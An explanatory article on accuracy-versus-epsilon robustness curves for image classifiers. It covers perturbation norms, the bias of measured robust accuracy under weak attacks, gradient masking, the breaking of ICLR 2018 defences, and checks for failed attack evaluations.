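# Accuracy-versus-epsilon curves: measuring how well image classifiers withstand adversarial attack

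## What an accuracy-versus-epsilon curve measures and how it is drawn

An accuracy-versus-epsilon curve shows how an image classifier's accuracy falls as an attacker is allowed to make larger changes to the images. The horizontal axis is epsilon (ε), the largest change the attacker may make to any one image. The vertical axis is the share of test images the classifier still labels correctly. Researchers also call the graph a robustness curve or a security evaluation curve, and they mainly use it to compare classifiers. A classifier whose curve lies above another's looks harder to fool.

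An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of an image, scores each label on a fixed list and returns the label with the highest score. Today it is almost always a neural network. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. The altered image usually looks the same as the original to a person.

Some of the interest in adversarial inputs comes from security, since people try to get malicious files past malware detectors. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, also give a reason that applies even when nobody is attacking the system. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. A deliberate search is much more likely to find it.

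Many published comparisons report accuracy at only one epsilon, and the choice of epsilon can decide the result. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, describe two earlier studies that disagreed on whether Transformers, a newer network design, withstand attack better than convolutional networks. They trace the conflict to the studies' different values of epsilon. Drawing the whole curve removes the dependence on one epsilon and shows where two curves cross, but a weak attack can still inflate the measured accuracy along the entire curve.

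### Norms, budgets and 8/255

Epsilon only has meaning relative to a norm, a rule that turns a list of pixel changes into one number. Four norms are in common use. The ℓ0 norm counts the pixels that changed, and the ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the changes (the square root of the sum of their squares), and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value.

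Computers store the red, green and blue values of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. The standard budget for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. This lets the attacker change each value by at most 8 of the 255 steps, about 3% of the full range, so a value of 100 can end anywhere from 92 to 108. A value of 3 can rise to 11 but fall only to 0, because the result must still be a valid image. The attacker may change all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image at once, each in whichever direction does the most harm.

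Budgets in different norms are not directly comparable. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, list the usual reference budgets for CIFAR-10 as 8/255 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1. Changing all 3,072 colour values in an image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. But an attacker with the ℓ2 budget could change a single colour value by 127 steps if the rest stayed the same, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids.

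Epsilon values can also mislead because papers use different pixel scales, so 8/255 in one paper can mean the same as 8 in another. *Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses both scales, with pixels from 0 to 1 for CIFAR-10 and from 0 to 255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 categories. The usual ℓ2 budget for ImageNet is 3.0 on the scale from 0 to 1, which equals 765 on the scale from 0 to 255.

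The curve is drawn on the assumption that a change within epsilon leaves the correct label unchanged. This assumption fails at large epsilon. Carlini and colleagues note that ℓ∞ noise of 0.2, or 51/255, makes most CIFAR-10 images completely unrecognizable. They also concede that norm budgets match real threats poorly, since a real attacker has no reason to respect a norm. They defend using these budgets on the grounds that a classifier that fails under small, norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

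### The true curve and the measured curve

For every test image x there is a smallest change that makes the classifier wrong. Call its size d(x), and set it to zero for an image that the classifier gets wrong already. The true robust accuracy at ε is the share of images whose distance exceeds ε:

T(ε) = (number of images with d(x) > ε) ÷ (number of images)

At ε = 0, the curve shows the clean accuracy, which is the accuracy on unaltered test images. As ε increases, the curve can only fall or stay level, because a change that fits within one budget also fits within every larger one. The inequality is strict, so an image with a distance of exactly 4 counts as misclassified at ε = 4.

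Nobody can compute d(x) by trying every possible change. With an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, each colour value has up to 17 permitted settings, so a CIFAR-10 image has up to 17^3,072 permitted versions, a number with nearly 3,800 digits. For some networks, researchers can prove a result that covers all these versions at once, which gives a certified accuracy. For the rest, they run an attack, which searches for a change that makes the classifier wrong. Most attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which small pixel changes raise the classifier's error fastest, either in one step (as FGSM does) or over many small ones (as PGD does).

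When an attack succeeds, it delivers an altered image, and anyone can check that image by running the classifier on it and measuring how far it lies from the original. So the distance that the attack found, call it a(x), is the size of a change that really does cause an error. The smallest such change may be smaller still, but it cannot be larger:

a(x) ≥ d(x) for every image

If the attack finds nothing at any size, a(x) counts as infinite and the inequality still holds. The measured robust accuracy M(ε) is the share of images with a(x) > ε. Every image that truly withstands ε also has a(x) > ε, so M(ε) is never below T(ε) on the same images. An attack can fail because no harmful change exists or because the search missed it, and both cases count as robustness in the measured curve.

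The error therefore always has the same sign, which is unusual in machine learning. An ordinary test score is as likely to flatter a model as to wrong it, and a larger test set shrinks the error. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, point out that a score under attack has no such property: it is biased towards robustness, and more test images do not remove the bias. They call the difference between the true risk and the risk under a particular attack the model's "obscurity" to that attack. If risk means the share of errors, obscurity is the attack gap:

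G(ε) = M(ε) − T(ε), which is never negative

The gap is as hard to compute as the true curve, but a stronger attack gives a minimum for it. PixelDefend, a defence that uses a generative model to clean each image before classification, kept 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in its original evaluation. Uesato and colleagues' attacks reduced this to less than 10%. The gap in the original evaluation was therefore at least 65 points, and possibly more, because the new attacks may also have missed some adversarial examples. On a network trained on PGD attacks, the same researchers lowered accuracy only slightly from the original 47%. The gap there could be small, or it could be large under both the original and the new attacks.

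Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its gradients. A black-box attacker may see only the scores, or only the labels, for images it submits. An attacker with no access at all builds adversarial examples on a substitute network and hopes that they also fool the target. Access does not change d(x) or the true curve, which describes where harmful changes exist. It affects only how many of those changes an attack is likely to find. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues confine their advice to white-box tests and tell researchers to assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

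### Accuracy and success rate

Some papers plot the attack success rate instead of the accuracy, and that curve rises where the accuracy curve falls. Whether the success rate equals 100% minus the accuracy depends on which images it includes.

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, compute accuracy over all test images but the success rate of an ordinary attack only over images that the classifier got right at the start. This makes sense, since an attacker deserves no credit for an error that was there already. The conversion is then

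accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − success rate)

as long as images that were wrong from the start stay on the list of errors. In Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, the success rate covers all images, the initial errors enter with a distance of zero, and accuracy is simply 1 minus the success rate. Take a classifier with 80% clean accuracy and an attack that fools it on half of the images it had right. The accuracy under attack is 40% either way, but the success rate is 50% by one convention and 60% by the other.

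The difference grows when the classifiers' clean accuracies differ. The CIFAR-10 classifiers that Dong and colleagues tested ranged from 66.3% to 94.1% accuracy on unaltered images. If an attack succeeded on half of the images that each classifier initially got right, the least accurate classifier would be left with about 33% accuracy and the most accurate with about 47%, but a plot of success rates would show 50% for both.

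In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the classifier to output one particular wrong label. If the classifier outputs a different wrong label, the attack fails but the classifier has still made an error. Subtracting a targeted success rate from 100% therefore does not give the classifier's accuracy. The curves below come from untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong label.

### Two ways of drawing the curve

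For each image, a minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error and returns the size of that change as a distance. The curve starts at the clean accuracy and drops by one image's share each time ε reaches the next distance in sorted order. With 1,000 images, each drop is 0.1 percentage points. One run per image gives the accuracy at every ε, so the values don't have to be chosen in advance.

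A fixed-budget attack searches for the most damaging change to an image within a given ε. The result for each image is only whether the attack succeeded at that ε, so each point on a curve needs a separate run. The computation grows with the number of points, and accuracy between them has to be estimated. To draw curves with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that serves as the standard test at a single ε, Scionis and colleagues had to run it at ten budgets for each model and joined the results with straight lines. Wu and colleagues tried dividing the range into 5, 10 and 20 parts and, in some of their plots, fitted a fifth-order polynomial through the points. Straight lines seem safer, since a polynomial can rise between two points even though true accuracy never increases with ε.

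A binary search on epsilon, done separately for each image, turns a fixed-budget attack into something like a minimum-norm attack. Carlini and colleagues, Dong and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues all describe this method. Suppose the attack fools the classifier on some image at 32/255. The next run uses 16/255. If it succeeds, the search continues between 0 and 16/255; if it fails, between 16/255 and 32/255. Five halvings locate the image's threshold to within 1/255, whereas testing every whole step would take 32 runs. The thresholds then go into the sorted list like any other distances.

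The halving assumes that an attack that fails at one ε would also fail at every smaller ε. If no adversarial example exists within a budget, none exists within a smaller one, because the larger budget contains the smaller. But an attack can fail at a large ε and succeed at a smaller one. Many attacks scale their steps to the budget, so a larger ε sends the attack along a different path, which may end at an image the classifier gets right. If an attack works on an image at 4/255, fails at 8/255 and works again at 16/255, a search that starts at 16/255 will succeed there, fail at 8/255 and never test a smaller budget. It will report a distance above 8/255 for an image that the same attack could have broken at 4/255, which again makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

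Running the attack at a full set of epsilons avoids this mistake, provided that you count each success at all larger epsilons too. A change that fooled the classifier at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so the image counts as misclassified at 8/255 even if the attack run there failed. Within a single run, many attack programs return the last altered image they reached, which may not be the best, so Cinà and colleagues record the best one found along the way.

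Searching over ε with a fixed-budget attack often works well in practice. Cinà and colleagues allowed every attack 2,000 passes through the network per image and used this search for the fixed-budget ones. On CIFAR-10 in the ℓ∞ norm, the two highest-ranked attacks were versions of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. APGD is a fixed-budget attack, but it outperformed attacks designed to find minimum distances.

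### The worst result for each image

Different attacks fail on different images, so careful evaluations run several and combine the results image by image, counting an image as correct only if every attack fails on it. For example, if a classifier labels ten images correctly, one attack might fool it on images 1 to 5 and another on images 4 to 8. Reporting the lowest accuracy under any single attack would give 50%, but the classifier withstands both attacks only on images 9 and 10, so its measured robust accuracy is 20%.

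When attacks produce distances instead of yes-or-no answers, the evaluator keeps the smallest distance any attack found for each image and draws the curve from those minima. Each minimum is the size of a real change that causes an error, so the combined curve still cannot drop below the true one. Adding another attack can only lower the curve or leave it unchanged. Carlini and colleagues say that in practice the strongest single attack often comes very close to the per-image result. They still recommend the per-image result, partly because it prevents claims such as "A beats B under one attack, and B beats A under another".

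The combined curve also provides a way to score attacks. For each image, AttackBench takes the smallest distance found by any attack it tested. It then divides the area between the clean-accuracy line and each attack's curve by the corresponding area for the combined curve, and averages this score over several models. It tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, and none scored 100%, so each missed a smaller distance that another had found for at least one image.

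The scores also varied between implementations of the same attack. On CIFAR-10 in the ℓ1 norm, APGD scored 90.9% in its original version and 26% in ART, a public library of attacks. Cinà and colleagues attributed this to a default setting. ART began each attack from five random starting points where the original used one, and the extra starts used up the allowance before the search reached small budgets. On ImageNet in ℓ2, it was the original version that scored low, at 36.2%, against 95.9% for another library's version with a different loss function (the quantity the attack tries to increase or decrease). Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) returned to these results a year later in *Evaluating the Evaluators* and warned against using library attacks without checking them first. A curve labelled only "APGD" could come from any of these versions.

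### A false lead in ten images

This invented example shows how an uneven attack can affect a comparison between two classifiers, A and B. Each is tested with the same attack on ten images. Distances are in units of 1/255 and listed in order of size.

| | Distances for the ten images |
|---|---|
| A, true | 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| A, found by the attack | 0, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 10, 12, 14, 16 |
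| B, true | 0, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 |
| B, found by the attack | 0, 2, 3, 5, 5, 6, 8, 8, 9, 11 |

Each classifier gets one image wrong before any attack, so both have 90% clean accuracy. At ε = 4, B's true accuracy is 60% and A's is 20%, because six of B's images and two of A's have true distances above 4. The accuracies measured with the attack rank the classifiers the other way. The attack finds distances of 4 or less for two of A's images (0 and 4) and three of B's (0, 2 and 3), which gives A 80% and B 70%.

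Nothing about ε = 4 is special, as the rest of the two curves shows. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| ε | A measured | A true | A's gap | B measured | B true | B's gap | Measured lead of A | True lead of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 | 0 | 90 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 50 | 40 | 80 | 80 | 0 | +10 | −30 |
| 4 | 80 | 20 | 60 | 70 | 60 | 10 | +10 | −40 |
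| 6 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 0 | +20 | −40 |
| 8 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 20 | 20 | 0 | +30 | −20 |
| 10 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 10 | +20 | 0 |

A's measured curve is never below B's, even though its true curve is never above B's. Someone who plotted both measured curves in full, with many points, would confidently conclude that A is more robust, when in fact B is. Comparing medians would give the same wrong answer, because the median distance at which the attack finds an error is 8 for A and 5.5 for B, while the true medians are 2.5 and 5.5. A looks like a network with gradient masking, which means that its gradients do not lead the attack to adversarial examples that exist. The attack does find errors on A's images, but only at several times the necessary distance.

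The arithmetic behind the table is short. By the definition of the attack gap, at any ε,

M_A = T_A + G_A and M_B = T_B + G_B

and subtracting gives

M_A − M_B = (T_A − T_B) + (G_A − G_B)

The measured difference is the true difference plus A's attack gap minus B's. At ε = 4, this gives −40 + (60 − 10) = +10.

A weak attack distorts a comparison between two classifiers when it overstates their accuracies by different amounts. If it overstated both by 30 percentage points, the difference between them would still be correct. There is good reason to expect unequal errors, because different defences may obstruct the same attack to very different degrees, and researchers may tune an attack on one model and run it with default settings on another.

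The identity also shows where further testing should go. Solved for the true lead, it reads

T_A − T_B = (M_A − M_B) − G_A + G_B

and since B's gap cannot be negative, A's true lead is at least its measured lead minus A's own gap. Anyone who wants to confirm that A is ahead therefore needs a limit on one unknown quantity, the gap of the apparent winner. Harder attacks on B can only widen A's measured lead. Harder attacks on A are the ones that could overturn it, and a researcher who has just built A has little reason to enjoy running them.

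### Sampling error and the choice of images

Test images are a sample, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different curve. If N images are a random draw and the measured accuracy is p, the usual 95% margin is

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ N)

Near 50% accuracy, the 95% margin of sampling error is about ±3.1 percentage points with 1,000 images and ±1.0 with 10,000. It shrinks as accuracy approaches 0% or 100%, to about ±1.9 points at 90% with 1,000 images. Both sample sizes are common. Dong and colleagues used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images but only 1,000 from ImageNet, and Scionis and colleagues used 1,000 per model. The points on a single curve come from the same images, so an unusually easy sample tends to raise neighbouring points together. A smooth curve is therefore not evidence that the sampling error is small.

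The margin of error applies to the measured accuracy and does not include the attack gap, which would remain even if the test set were infinite. With 10,000 images, PixelDefend's original 75% accuracy would have had a margin of less than one percentage point, while the attack gap was at least 65 points.

The choice of images affects the difference between two classifiers' accuracies more than it affects either accuracy alone. Suppose classifier A scores 51% and classifier B scores 49%, each on its own random sample of 1,000 images. The two sampling errors are independent, so the margin of error on the difference is about ±4.4 points. A's lead could easily be luck, for instance if its sample happened to contain more easy images.

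Now suppose that both classifiers face the same 1,000 images. An easy photograph helps both and a hard one hurts both, so much of the luck cancels. What remains comes from the images on which the classifiers disagree. If only A withstands the attack on a share u of the images and only B on a share v, the difference is u − v and its margin is

±1.96 × √((u + v − (u − v)²) ÷ N)

With u = 6% and v = 4%, the accuracies can still be 51% and 49%, but the margin on the difference falls to about ±2.0 points. With 10,000 shared images it would be ±0.6, compared with ±1.4 for separate draws. Calculating this narrower margin requires the results for each image, because two published averages do not show how often the classifiers disagreed.

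## Signs in a curve that the attack has failed

Some measured curves have shapes that no true curve can have. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) listed five such warning signs in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, and Carlini and colleagues included them in a longer checklist a year later. Most of the tests compare two attacks or two budgets, one of which must do at least as well as the other. If it does worse, the attack has missed adversarial examples that exist.

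### Shapes that a true curve cannot have

True accuracy never rises with epsilon, so a rise in the measured curve means that the attack missed some adversarial examples. Chance in the choice of images cannot explain the rise, because the same images are used at every ε. In an extreme case from *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples at 16/255 and then attacked it with FGSM, whose single large step overshoots the harmful changes. The network scored 71.0% on unaltered images, 77.0% at 8/255 and 88.5% at 16/255, so the attack was correcting some of the network's mistakes. PGD reduced accuracy to 0% at both 8/255 and 16/255.

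Accuracy that rises with ε shows a flaw in the attack, but not necessarily in the model. A robust network could produce a rising curve too if the attacker chose a bad step size. Multi-step attacks can also have this problem. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that APGD's results moved up and down with ε on one classifier of ballot marks.

Carrying successes forward from smaller budgets to larger ones stops the curve from rising. In Gomes's example, the repaired curve could not exceed 71%, because the images that the network got wrong at the start would stay wrong. But the true accuracy at 8/255 is zero, so the repaired curve could still be off by as much as 71 points. The repair also removes the rise that warns of a failed attack, which is a reason to look at the raw results first. Minimum-norm attacks never produce this warning sign, because a curve drawn from sorted distances can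 only fall.

Accuracy must also drop to chance or below at large ε. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, none is more than 0.5 away from mid-grey, so an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can turn every test image into the same grey square. The classifier gives that square a single label, so its true accuracy at ε = 0.5 is at most 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes. At ε = 1 the attacker can replace any image with any other, so accuracy must be zero unless the classifier gives every possible image the same label.

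Carlini and colleagues work out a similar limit for the ℓ2 norm on MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The median distance from a digit to the closest image with a different label is less than 9, so any claim of median robustness above 9 must be wrong.

An attack that fails at perturbation budgets large enough to guarantee success has missed adversarial examples that exist. This failure doesn't show how far the measured accuracy is from the true robust accuracy at 8/255, where the same attack may work better or worse. The test also requires a curve that extends to large budgets, and Carlini and colleagues advise extending it until accuracy reaches zero.

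### Comparing one attack with another

An iterative attack could take the same step as a single-step attack and stop there, so it should do at least as well. If PGD leaves a higher accuracy than FGSM, it has probably reached a point where every small step looks worse for the attacker, although better points lie further away. The cause may simply be that the step size is too large. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss after each iteration for a single image and trying smaller steps if the loss jumps up and down.

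A white-box attack should do at least as well as a black-box attack, because an attacker with full access can always ignore the gradients. The original evaluation of thermometer encoding, a defence that converts each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, failed this test. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of about 8/255, the defence kept 80% accuracy under the white-box attack but only 67% against adversarial examples made on a different network. The white-box result therefore overstated the defence's accuracy by at least 13 points. The true gap was much larger, since Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 30% when they attacked the defence properly.

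Comparing only the average accuracy under each attack can hide this failure, so Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the attacks image by image. A gradient-free attack should succeed on very few images where a gradient-based one fails. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended networks, runs a version of this test automatically. According to Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, it flags an evaluation when the one black-box attack in AutoAttack leaves a lower accuracy than the three gradient-based ones. They add that this check will miss some flawed evaluations, because black-box attacks have a harder search to do. It is also known to miss failures on networks that behave randomly, since these tend to defeat gradient-free attacks as well.

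Random sampling must not find errors that gradients miss. Athalye and colleagues suggest drawing 100,000 or more random points within ε. If blind draws hit adversarial examples that the attack overlooked, the attack is very poor. A pass means almost nothing, though, and some arithmetic shows why. Suppose a classifier's score is a plain sum of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, all with the same weight w. The worst change within ε shifts the score by 3,072wε. Random changes, drawn evenly between −ε and ε, mostly cancel, and the standard deviation of their effect is

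wε × √(3,072 ÷ 3) = 32wε

In a plain sum, random changes mostly cancel out, and the worst possible change is 96 standard deviations from the mean. Random sampling would therefore find an error only on images that were already very close to being misclassified. Real networks are not plain sums, but random changes cancel in much the same way.

The last test is to double the number of iterations. If accuracy falls, the first run stopped too early. Pintor and colleagues describe a defence, made of several networks, whose accuracy was 48% under the 10 steps of PGD used in its original evaluation and 0% under 100 steps. Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at 8/255 usually converge within 100 to 1,000 iterations, although they cite one case that needed a million. If doubling doesn't change accuracy, the attack has stopped improving, possibly because it is stuck.

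### Passing the tests

Carlini and colleagues call their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They expect that completely ineffective defences could satisfy every item, and they point out that a network trained on PGD attacks, one of the strongest defences of the time, did not satisfy them all.

Gomes's results include a curve that looks sound but overstates robustness. Feature Scatter, a published form of adversarial training, had 87.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. PGD reduced this to 67.5% at 8/255, 61.5% at 16/255 and 0% with no limit, so the curve fell as it should. FGSM reduced accuracy less than PGD at both budgets. SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the classifier's scores, left 67.0% at 8/255, close to PGD's figure. These tests showed no sign of a problem, but AutoAttack left 39.0%, so PGD's figure at 8/255 was at least 28.5 points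 too high.

### The defences of ICLR 2018

Athalye and colleagues attacked the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. They tested each defence under the conditions stated in its paper. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the attacks broke six of those completely and one partly.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that follows from the design of a defence, and distinguishes three kinds. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because some part of the defence has no usable derivative. Stochastic gradients come from defences that act at random, so a gradient computed for one random draw is a poor guide to the next. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a long chain of computations, which makes the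 gradient extremely small or extremely large.

| Defence | How it works | Gradients | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Converts colour values to ones and zeros | Shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compresses or rebuilds the image | Shattered | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detects suspicious inputs | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off random parts of the network | Stochastic | 0% |
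| Randomization | Resizes and pads the image at random | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Cleans the image with a generative model | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Same idea, different generative model | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |

Against shattered gradients, the attacker runs the defence unchanged but replaces the broken part with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, a method called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If a defence only cleans the image, its output is close to its input, so the attacker can compute the gradient as if the cleaning step did nothing. Against stochastic gradients, the attacker averages over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation. Ten draws per step were enough against stochastic activation pruning. "Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization" had dismissed an attack over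 a larger set of random choices as "computationally impossible", but that attack reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

Where the gradient vanishes or explodes, the attacker can search over different variables to avoid differentiating through the long chain of computations. In practice, BPDA was enough to break PixelDefend and to partly break Defense-GAN, which was tested only on MNIST. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would have had 0% accuracy, since adversarial examples exist among the images its generative model can produce. The real version reproduces those images imperfectly, so the attack that used them failed.

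The figure for thermometer encoding is for the encoding alone, while the 30% mentioned earlier is for the encoding combined with adversarial training. Adversarial training alone kept 47% accuracy, so the encoding had made the network less robust while appearing to add more than 30 points. The two defences that did not rely on masking were both forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not push their accuracy below what had been claimed.

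### Looking inside the attack

A curve shows only the final result of each attack. Pintor and colleagues instead monitor the attack while it runs, using six indicators that each detect one kind of failure.

| Failure | When the indicator fires | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or its computation returns an error | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes to the image shift the loss by 10% or more on average | Average over random draws |
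| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later image that fails | Keep the best image |
| Incomplete optimization | The last 10 iterations still brought at least 1% of the total improvement | More or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The result fools the attacker's substitute but not the defence | Attack the whole defence |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no limit on ε | Change the loss function |

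The PGD programs in the four most-used Python attack libraries all had a flaw called silent success, in which the attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later point that the model classifies correctly. On one defence, this hid successful attacks on 33% of the images.

Pintor and colleagues applied the indicators to seven defences, using 100 test images for each. At least one indicator fired in every original evaluation. After the remedies, accuracies that had ranged from 32% to 95% fell to 9% or less. No indicator fired in two other evaluations that the researchers considered sound, of an undefended network and an adversarially trained one. This is encouraging, but the researchers chose most of the defences because they already knew the evaluations were wrong, and two sound cases are too few to estimate how often the indicators give false alarms.

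Pintor and colleagues then tested six well-regarded networks, most of them from RobustBench, with two versions of APGD. The unconstrained-failure indicator fired on all six, and they called the evaluations unreliable. That conclusion seems too strong. One of the networks, by Carmon and colleagues, apparently also appears in Gomes's study. With no limit on ε, one version of APGD failed on four of ten images and the other on three, whereas Gomes's PGD succeeded on every image. At an ε of 8/255, the two versions of APGD reduced accuracy to 59% and 55%, and AutoAttack reduced it to 57% in Gomes's tests. The indicator correctly identified an attack that gets stuck at large ε, but there is no sign that this inflated the accuracy at 8/255. Pintor and colleagues also note that a stronger attack may still lower the accuracy when no indicator fires.

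Gomes tried five measures of the degree of masking and judged two the best. One compares the direction of the FGSM change with that of the PGD change (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). The other compares successive PGD changes in the same way. At 8/255, the first measure was 0.72 for a PGD-trained network and 0.07 for the FGSM-trained network with the rising curve. Most of the other published defences scored between 0.65 and 0.77, but Feature Scatter scored 0.48, so the measure identified a network that the simpler tests had missed.

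Two ordinary networks with no defence scored 0.06 and 0.07, yet PGD breaks them easily. A low score shows that the first gradient is a poor guide to where the adversarial examples lie, but it does not show that an iterative attack has missed any. Gomes chose his measures partly by how well they tracked the difference between FGSM and AutoAttack accuracy, which would favour measures of FGSM's failure. His paper is also a single-author preprint with drafting notes still in the text, so the rankings need independent confirmation.

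### Planting a known adversarial example

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test the attack on a problem with a known answer. They modify the defended network so that an adversarial example is certain to exist, then check whether the original attack finds it. For each test image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw random altered images, some well inside the permitted region and some exactly at distance ε.
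2. Run them all through the network up to its last layer, which stays unchanged.
3. Train a new last layer with two labels, one for the original and the inner images and the other for the images at distance ε. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip this test image.
4. Run the original attack on the modified network.

Every image drawn at distance ε is now an adversarial example within the budget. An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the test images. Zimmermann and colleagues also run a random search with about as many tries as the attack. If the random search succeeds nearly as often, the test was too easy to be informative.

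The researchers applied the test to 13 published defences, all of which turned out to have been evaluated with flawed attacks. It detected the flaws in 11 cases, including two defences that had not been broken before. For one of these two, the original attack found the planted examples only 4% of the time, because a setting left on by mistake changed the network's behaviour during the attack. After fixing this and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the researchers reduced the defence's accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less. The other defence relied on a detector that the original attack had ignored, and its accuracy fell from 99% to below 12%.

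The two flawed evaluations that passed did so for different reasons. In one, the attack worked, but it was set to push each image away from the label the network predicted instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the error on images the network already got wrong. The test could not reveal this flaw because the modified network starts with no errors. The other evaluated Feature Scatter. Random search found the planted examples more than 75% of the time, and the researchers could not make the test harder.

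An attack that fails the test can still break a defence. For four of the defences, the improved attacks that broke them also failed the test. The test is most useful when an attack leaves accuracy high and someone wants to treat that as evidence of robustness.

### Checks in use in 2025 and 2026

Authors still cite the signs from 2018 to defend their results. *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of an object detector, argues against gradient masking partly on the grounds that white-box attacks did much more damage than adversarial examples transferred from other networks. But the transferred examples had almost no effect, so white-box attacks could easily do more damage, and the study did not try black-box attacks that query the detector itself.

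*DRIFT* (2025) proposes a defence and checks its gradients directly. The gradients were neither tiny nor huge, and they closely matched the change in loss when the researchers altered the image slightly. This is good evidence that the gradient is correct at the image itself, but an attack has to change the image by more than that. Gomes's FGSM-trained network had unusually large gradients, and FGSM still failed when it followed the first one for 8/255.

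Software can also screen for masking automatically. Talluri (2026), in *Auto-ART*, presents a tool that does this before running computationally intensive attacks, and reports that it was correct for 92% of the configurations it flagged. This figure is self-reported, and it doesn't account for masked networks that the tool missed, which would go on to produce inflated curves. Talluri cites 2025 work by Li and colleagues, who found that even TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, masks gradients under some training settings.

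Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of PGD attacks on small networks trained on images of clothing, using 3,000 images per network. The adversarially trained networks differed substantially in robust accuracy, but the average loss and the alignment of successive gradients were similar across them. The number of steps before the first error distinguished them better. However, this measure has the same bias as measured accuracy, because if masking slows an attack, the network appears more robust.

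## Networks trained on single-step attacks

The rising curve in Gomes's tests came from a network trained on FGSM examples, which classified more images correctly under FGSM than without it. Researchers had seen the same effect on a much larger scale in 2016. Networks trained this way often score well against the attack they trained on, but their accuracy falls close to zero under an attack with more steps. This happens because of the approximation behind FGSM.

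### One step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced FGSM in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Write L(x) for the loss on an image x with its correct label, so that a higher loss means a worse answer. The gradient g has one component for each of the n colour values, and each component is the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. For a small change δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

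An ℓ∞ limit lets every δᵢ lie anywhere between −ε and ε, whatever the others do. The attacker can therefore maximize each term separately, by choosing +ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative:

δ = ε × sign(g)

Under the approximation, this raises the loss by ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|). The change depends only on the signs of the gradient, so a colour value with a tiny effect on the loss moves as far as one with a large effect. The attack needs only one gradient computation.

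If the gradient of the loss is the same everywhere within ε of the image, FGSM's linear approximation is exact, and no other change within ε raises the loss more. FGSM also reaches the highest loss within ε if the gradient varies but none of its components changes sign, because the loss then keeps rising as each pixel moves in the direction FGSM chose.

Logistic regression, a two-class method, meets the weaker condition. It adds up the pixel values with fixed weights and converts the sum into a probability, so raising a given pixel in an image always changes the loss in the same direction. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. Its error rate was 1.6% on unaltered digits and 99% under FGSM at ε = 0.25, with pixel values from 0 to 1. FGSM is exact for this classifier, so the remaining 1% is its true robust accuracy at that ε.

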